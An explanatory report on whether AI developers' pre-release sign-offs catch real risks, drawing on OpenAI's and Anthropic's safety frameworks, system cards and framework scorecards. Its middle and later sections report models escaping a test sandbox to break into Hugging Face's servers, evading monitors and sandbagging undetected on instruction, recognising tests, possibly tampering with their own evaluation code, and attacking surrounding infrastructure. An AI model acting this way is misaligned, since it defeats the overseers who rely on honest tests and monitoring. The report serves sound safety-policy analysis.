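# Do launch sign-offs for AI models catch the risks that materialize?

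## What a launch sign-off is and how to judge whether it works

A launch sign-off is an AI developer's decision that it may release a model, made after completing a set list of tests and reviews. The list is based on a frontier safety framework, a policy in which the developer publishes which severe risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

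Who signs off depends on the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

It is harder than it looks to tell whether a launch sign-off catches the harms that come later, because a careful process can miss a danger and a careless one may be followed by no harm.

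### How one model got from training to release

Anthropic described the steps for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026 and has since replaced with newer models. It began testing during training and saved "snapshots" of the model. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Refusals hide what a model knows, so these versions show its abilities more clearly. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions, others on hacking or on working independently. To be cautious, Anthropic pooled the scores from every snapshot, so that a strength in any one of them counted.

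Three specialist teams wrote a capability report based on automated tests, "uplift trials" that measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, and red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to get dangerous help or behavior out of the model. A separate Alignment Stress Testing team then criticized the report. The report and the criticism both went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive.

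Those two had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another concerned the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. They concluded that the model had crossed neither, and Anthropic released it under a set of safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic also published a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and their results, and planned to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model shortly after launch.

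### Doing a step and supporting a claim

Each item on a list like this can be either a procedural check or a substantive one. A developer satisfies a procedural check, such as "Experts red-teamed the model," by carrying out a step or producing a document. A substantive check, such as "Red-teaming shows that the model cannot stand in for a top weapons scientist," is much harder to satisfy because it requires evidence that supports a stated claim about risk.

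Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives an idea of how much harder this is. Experts worked with the model on scenarios for catastrophic attacks and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Since no expert gave a 4, the scores support the claim that the model falls short of world-leading experts. But the chemists disagreed so widely that the ratings are only a rough measure, and the ratings alone don't establish that a model rated low in an exercise would give a real attacker little help.

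The gap is wider for hacking. Staff ran the cybersecurity benchmarks on Opus 4.6, and the model solved close to 100% of one of them, Cybench, when it had 30 attempts at each task. Anthropic concluded that its existing tests could no longer track progress in this area. Ticking off "cyber evaluations complete" would have been accurate, but it would not have supported any claim about safety.

The researcher threshold gives a third pair, in which the procedural item is that Anthropic surveyed 16 employees and the substantive claim is that the model cannot do a researcher's whole job. Anthropic could easily have ruled the threshold out if Opus 4.6 had scored low enough on benchmarks, but the model had roughly reached the cutoff, so the company relied on general impressions and the survey. None of the 16 believed the model could do the whole job with the tools available then or soon, but some thought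 it might with sufficiently powerful "scaffolding", the software around a model that supplies it with tools and organizes its work. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance. Anthropic disclosed all this and wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out the thresholds with confidence.

Procedural checks are useful because a company cannot support a claim about red-teaming without doing some, and an outsider can verify that a document exists far more easily than that its reasoning holds. But these checks leave the quality of the work to whoever does it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed culture rather than a missing rule, because the rush from one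 launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, adding more checks would not help much.

### Three questions to ask about any risk

A sign-off has caught a risk only if the risk was on the list of risks to check, the check detected it, and the result changed the decision. These conditions roughly follow the stages of ordinary risk management, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* as identifying risks, analyzing them, evaluating whether they are acceptable, and mitigating them.

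Risks get onto the list through threat models, which are accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what would stop it. In one of Anthropic's, someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and the AI model supplies the missing know-how. The safeguards meant to stop this are filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, limits on who may bypass those filters, and rewards for people who report ways around them. Writing a threat model for every plausible misuse is laborious, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

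A risk can change a launch decision even when the developer's framework sets no formal threshold for it. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its framework had no formal threshold for cyber risks at any level. Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later and could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic withheld it from general release, gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work, and noted that its framework had not required this. Staff were testing for cyber risks anyway, and the people in charge acted on the results. They deserve credit for that, but nobody outside the company could have predicted it from reading the framework.

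A test may miss a risk even when the risk is listed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When OpenAI's staff used the model on a limited basis, they found new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Bengio and colleagues point to a more general difficulty, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

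Tests can also go wrong for more mundane reasons. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was evaluating it. The company did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could tamper with its own measurements. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered late in the process that oversights had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

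A sign-off also involves a decision, and test results plainly affected the one OpenAI made about its model GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that tests had led it to rate the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating, and that it had delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened safeguards. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited group of organizations got the model first and paying customers got it some days later.

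Another finding about the same model did not stop the launch. On release day, OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI weighed this against other tests, in which Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the older model, and went ahead with extra monitoring. An outsider can see that the company knew about the problem, but whether it gave the finding enough weight is a matter of judgment. The answer to the third question is often this unclear.

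### Why the public record is so hard to read

An incident is an event in which a model's behavior or use caused harm, or came close to it, outside a test. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI events, uses a narrower definition, in which an "incident" is an event where harm has occurred and a "hazard" is one where harm is only plausible. Near misses are worth including here because they expose the same gaps in sign-offs as harmful events do, and there are more of them.

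Counting incidents is a poor way to judge sign-offs because it captures only their failures. Every incident after a release involves a model that somebody cleared, and a harm that a sign-off prevented doesn't appear in the count.

Suppose developers propose 100 launches, and 10 of the models would cause a serious incident if released. The sign-off stops 6 of those 10 and mistakenly stops 9 of the 90 harmless models. Of the 85 models it clears, 4 cause serious incidents, or 4.7%, compared with 10% if there were no sign-off. The sign-off therefore prevents 6 of the 10 serious incidents, even though every incident that does occur comes from a model that passed it.

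Now suppose a sign-off stops nothing. Developers propose 85 launches, 4 of the models are dangerous, and all 85 launches go ahead. The public sees the same record as before, 85 releases and 4 incidents, even though this sign-off is worthless.

Publishing the number of stopped launches would not show whether a sign-off works either. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed models are dangerous, and a committee blocks 20 launches more or less at random, stopping 1 dangerous model and 19 harmless ones. The committee looks strict because it blocked more launches than the useful sign-off did. But 4 of the 80 models it cleared cause incidents, which is 5%, the same rate as with no committee.

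| Sign-off | Proposed | Dangerous | Dangerous stopped | Harmless stopped | Cleared | Incidents | Rate among cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 100 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 85 | 4 | 4.7% |
| Stops nothing | 85 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 4 | 4.7% |
| Stops at random | 100 | 5 | 1 | 19 | 80 | 4 | 5.0% |
| Useful, but models more dangerous | 100 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 80 | 8 | 10.0% |

The general rule is short. Call the share of proposed models that are dangerous *b*, the share of dangerous models that the sign-off stops *h*, and the share of harmless models that it stops *f*. The incident rate among cleared models is then

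*b*(1 − *h*) / [*b*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

A sign-off lowers the incident rate only if *h* is larger than *f*. When the two are equal, the sign-off does not distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and the expression reduces to *b*, the rate without any sign-off. The public sees the final rate but cannot directly observe *b*, *h* or *f*, so an outside observer might conclude that a sign-off had got worse when there were simply more dangerous models. For example, the last row of the table has the same *h* and *f* as the first (60% and 10%) but twice as many dangerous models, and its incident rate is more than double.

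There is little information about stopped launches. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made when it restructured, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board committee on safety. Kolter said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that "many other times" its requests for more data had ended up delaying a model. The group welcomed this but pointed out that the details of when and why are missing. Without them, nobody can say whether those delays resemble the first row of the table or the third.

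Some decisions also fall between stopping a model and clearing it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the models may never have been dangerous enough to need them.

A good outcome doesn't show that the process behind it was sound. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was "breaking down" and not on track to give reliable answers for a stronger model.

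One method is to ask the three questions about an individual incident, which can locate a failure but cannot give a success rate. Another is to reconstruct what would have happened under different safeguards. OpenAI attempted this after disclosing in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack grew out of an evaluation, so a check at launch came at the wrong point in the process to stop it. OpenAI later ran retrospective tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. That conclusion needs outside confirmation because OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, but the tests address what would have happened otherwise, which a count of incidents cannot do.

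## What the published safety frameworks require before release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good one to follow from start to finish because it specifies the reports staff must write and the people who must act on them. OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025 and was still using the framework in September 2026 to rate GPT-6 Astra.

### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", the kind OpenAI watches most closely, if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that measure the capability. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with older tools,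 and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for three categories of risk: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI studies five others as "Research Categories" without giving them thresholds. One is "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently on a test than in real conditions. Version 2 dropped persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before adding it to the main list. This is reasonable for a testing program, but it means a danger stays off the list for as long as nobody knows how to test for it.

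Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" when it opens up a new kind of route. In cybersecurity, a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical is that, for several months, a generation of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

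Before a release, staff run automated tests and compare the results with levels they set in advance. They test a helpful-only version of the model with the best scaffolding available, to estimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

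If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways this release could lead to the harm, match each one to safeguards, describe how well they work, and assess the remaining risk. Suppose a model has reached High for biology. One risk is that a novice gets laboratory instructions by using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The safeguards might be refusal training and a monitor that blocks dangerous answers. As evidence, staff could report how much effort red-teamers needed to get past both, and how quickly the company fixed known jailbreaks. OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed.

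The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and suggests changes. Leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) can accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

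### Which of these checks are substantive

A common charge against sign-offs is that they verify only that procedures exist. Sorting the main requirements is a simple way to test it.

| Requirement | What satisfies it | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Run automated tests on every covered model | Staff run the tests | Procedural |
| Submit a Capabilities Report | The group receives the report | Procedural |
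| Determine whether the model has crossed a threshold | Evidence about what the model can do | Substantive |
| Match routes to harm with safeguards | A list, which is useful only if it includes the routes that matter | Both |
| Show how well the safeguards work | Measurements against a standard that staff set | Substantive |
| "Sufficiently minimize" the remaining risk | Evidence that persuades the group | Substantive |
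| Get a recommendation and a decision | The right people make them | Procedural |
| Publish test results and the reasons for release | OpenAI publishes them | Procedural |

The most important steps in OpenAI's written rules require evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and remaining risk. A company that followed the procedure perfectly but had no evidence that its safeguards worked would not meet the framework's requirements.

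The framework's weakness is its standard of proof, because it leaves staff to decide how effective each safeguard must be and gives no figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Two honest reviewers could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the model should pass, and an outsider couldn't show that either was wrong.

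In April 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its framework therefore called for a halt to further development of such a model until the company had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that its Astra model might be Critical, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run and many other Astra workloads. Some Astra training continued under new security requirements,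 which the company had been defining and putting in place over the previous weeks.

Whether that was the halt the framework called for depends on whether OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by then, and OpenAI was the judge of that.

### How the companies' frameworks compare

Other developers' frameworks have similar components. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists several, including conditions for halting development, a schedule of evaluations, and some form of internal and external oversight. Some companies commit more firmly than others.

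In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them (for example, with safeguards and security), and governance. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths.

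A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% if it covered it moderately well, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups, another did it for governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The "peer ceiling" below is the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the 12 companies.

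| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identifying risks | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

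Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The company replaced that version with version 3 in February 2026.

Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four risk areas the researchers suggested: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI that does AI research. But it lost marks for relying on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta did best at explaining how a harm would unfold. Its framework includes scenarios such as an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network, along with the abilities a model would need to carry it out.

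xAI also described threats in some detail but scored only 5% for treatment. A draft of its framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. By then xAI had already released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. It had also released that model without a model card (another name for a system card), despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

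The industry's weakest point was finding risks that nobody has listed yet. No company scored above 10% on this, because none commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. This makes the frameworks weak on the first of the three questions about any risk, which is whether it was on the list at all. All 12 companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For loss of control over a model, they mostly described research directions instead of safeguards. Few described anyone independent enough to object, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

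Small differences in rank mean little. AI Lab Watch, which also grades developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it counts safety work besides the framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

A bigger limitation is that the study scores whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could score well on capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. The study is strong evidence of gaps in the written commitments, but it does not test whether companies with higher scores have fewer incidents. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because there are only 12 companies and their models differ so much in ability and use.

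A company could score 75% on governance by copying the best provisions its competitors already have, so the typical score of 20% has little to do with a lack of knowledge. In risk analysis, the same copying would get it only to 39%, which suggests that the industry has yet to work out good methods.

### Arguments about written rules

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, objects that these frameworks imply a confidence nobody can justify. To release a model because it falls below a threshold, a company has to trust that its tests brought out the model's full abilities and that the threshold is lower than the point where danger begins.

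OpenAI concedes much of the first point. It treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do, since scaffolding and other techniques keep improving. As a precaution, it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. That is a reasonable way to handle doubt about a model's abilities, but it doesn't address the second point, because the threshold itself may still be in the wrong place.

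The best argument for written rules is that a company can settle them before it is under pressure to launch a model. OpenAI defined a Critical cyber capability 16 months before it had a model that might qualify. When it determined on August 7, 2026, that Astra might qualify, it began monitoring all use of the model that involved tools and applied its strictest security to Astra's workloads. The monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the wider security work. It's hard to say how much of this response was due to the threshold, because OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face break-in a month earlier as a reason for slowing down.

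Published rules also let outsiders catch a company that breaks them. Anyone could see that xAI had released Grok 4 without the promised results, and those who had kept the draft could see that its thresholds were gone. Stelling and colleagues add that a change log with reasons helps outsiders distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat from earlier commitments. OpenAI's version 2 includes a change log.

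The frameworks' exceptions and vague wording make them easier to set aside under pressure. Most of the 12 companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, provided that it announces the change, the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Several companies measure risk relative to competitors in some way, and Stelling and colleagues worry that this could cause standards to slip across the industry.

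### What the law checks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers models they use internally as well as those they release. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

If a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to make vague ones. For example, a company that writes "we will pause development" takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we may consider pausing."

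The European Union sets more requirements for what a safety framework contains. Under its AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria, so they can't comply just by publishing any framework they like and following it. This comes closer to checking the quality of a company's reasoning, but how close depends on how critically the office reads the frameworks.

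OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework.

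One unusually useful requirement is that OpenAI must write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. This is a substantive check that remains useful after launch. Suppose the company approves a model because attackers would need a rare skill to misuse it. If a free tool later replaces that skill, anyone who has the document can see that the approval should be reviewed.

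The frameworks are much less developed for newer risk areas. OpenAI describes its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory, except those for self-improvement. It sets no levels for manipulation, which it thinks companies may handle better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand.

### Reviews before staff use a model

A review before release comes late if a model can do damage inside the company that built it. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge during development.

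The Preparedness Framework already covered some internal use. It applied to agents deployed only internally if they substantially advanced the frontier, and it required safeguards against misbehavior by a model rated High for cybersecurity before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a more general system that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about the document. The review assesses both the model and its safeguards.

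OpenAI does not yet trust alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own, so during research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolated environment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's first review comes before employees use the model for ordinary work. That use gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change in the level of danger. Staff test whether the model gets around security restrictions and how easily they can monitor it. They also replay records of past work from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. The filters that block help with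 cyberattacks and biological weapons are the same for employees as for the public.

The second review comes before public release. OpenAI runs more safety evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes a system card, and outside testers examine the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts that monitors raised while employees were using the model. These alerts are valuable evidence because they come from real work rather than a test's imitation of it.

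The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. Because the group's checks are optional, it is unclear how often anyone outside the responsible team reviews the decisions.

The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a pre-release review would not have applied to it. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring during the research stage. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* begins to set out the safety documentation that OpenAI thinks developers should need before continuing a frontier training run.

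## How test results in a system card become a decision to release

Test scores don't measure harm. To decide whether to release a model, a developer chooses tasks that represent a danger, tries to bring out the model's full ability, scores the results, compares them with a threshold and draws a conclusion about the real world. Any of these steps can go wrong, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is detailed enough to show how.

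### From a danger to a score

At OpenAI's High threshold for biology, the danger is that a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon. Staff can't test that directly, so they start from the hypothesis that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially know-how that people rarely write down, and give the model four sets of questions about troubleshooting lab work. A high score overstates the danger if novices usually fail for some other reason, while a low score understates it if the model can help in ways the questions don't cover.

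Staff also have to get the model to show what it knows, which safety training makes harder. On one set of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But Astra had refused or only partly answered some questions, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice.

A model could also hide its ability. OpenAI's testers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid getting caught. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate failures, compared with nearly 100% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that held back in its real tests. The experiment doesn't show that Astra did so, because here it was following instructions.

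Scores can be too high as well. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, on which Astra's success rate was 31.5%.

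Setting the thresholds involves more guesswork. For the High level in biology, OpenAI mostly uses the scores of strong human experts. For Critical, it uses four tests of biological prediction and design, and it admits that setting thresholds for three of them is difficult. It settled on provisional figures after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. On the fourth test, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell will assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600. Astra fell short on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical for biology.

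### Why failing a test is weak evidence

A single working attack proves that the model can produce one, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too few tries, the wrong tools or too little time.

Suppose a model succeeds at a hard task once in every 100 attempts. Testers who let it try five times have a 95% chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and in hacking it's usually obvious when an attempt has worked.

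The number of tasks matters too. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, included seven challenges in its hardest "Elite" class, and Astra solved none of them. A model able to solve a third of all such challenges would still fail all seven in a random sample about 6% of the time. The result makes a high success rate unlikely, but Astra's true rate could still be high enough to be dangerous.

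The weight of a test result also depends on whom the testers are standing in for. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but might not match a government with expert staff and a large budget. Because such governments' capabilities are classified, evaluators can't easily tell how far short they fall. If evaluators fail to get a model to do something, that might be decent evidence that lone amateurs would fail too, but poor evidence that intelligence agencies would.

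### The evidence that Astra was Critical

It is easier to show that a model has crossed a threshold than that it hasn't, because success on a test is more informative than failure. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI believed that the model had reached that level.

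The most persuasive evidence came from long tests on a real browser and the core of a real operating system. Staff gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate AI agents. Human experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. This restriction mattered because the definition of Critical concerns what a model can do without human help.

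In 29 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the defenses in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and 12 hours later it succeeded against the public release. In the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain higher privileges.

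Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reports this without explaining how the result fits with its own findings. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "hardened," or it may have given the model less time and fewer agents than OpenAI did.

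On a strict reading, the published evidence may not quite meet the definition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, because it covers only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI still chose the stricter rating, even though it delayed the product. That makes the rating more credible than a borderline decision to choose the lower one would have been.

### What the rating changed

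OpenAI planned its safeguards around the possibility that Astra could cause severe harm, either because a malicious user directed it or because it attacked something without being asked. The scenarios included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a breach of the international financial system that caused billions of dollars in losses.

For internal use, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and required it to pass new alignment tests before staff could use it. The company restricted use at first, then made the model more widely available as a coding agent. For public use, OpenAI combined refusal training with classifiers that block dangerous answers, tighter limits on suspicious accounts, and a monitor that can halt the model if it seems to be exceeding its instructions.

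The evidence for these safeguards is substantial. Without the classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automated attackers found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added fixes. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria and found none.

OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model facing a very hard hacking exercise would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without production safeguards and that Astra never did. That is a big improvement on a narrow test, though some of it may be because Astra recognized that it was being tested. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that observing no failures does not show that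 a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI gave different users different levels of access to Astra. Under the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI opened the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers before extending it to Daybreak Blue. Safety therefore depended on the safeguards working for general users and on the vetting working for those with special access.

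Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The monitor for unauthorized behavior doesn't cover one of OpenAI's developer interfaces. For some requests through another, it can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action could happen before the monitor intervenes.

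Leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient after reading an internal Safeguards Report. The public gets only a summary because the full report contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but neither the summary nor the framework specifies how well the safeguards had to work. Outsiders can check much of the reasoning behind the Critical rating, but they mostly have to trust leadership's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient.

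### A model judged below the threshold

On September 22, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the system card and rated both High for cybersecurity but below Critical.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| The same, with recently disclosed flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Finding flaws in JavaScript engines (SEC-Bench Pro) | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
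| Breaking software like that in OpenAI's own systems (Sandbox Bench) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

OpenAI based its argument on a comparison of GPT-6 Sol and Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already rated below Critical. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as the earlier model, and Luna did worse. The Safety Advisory Group considered the evidence as a whole and found it sufficient.

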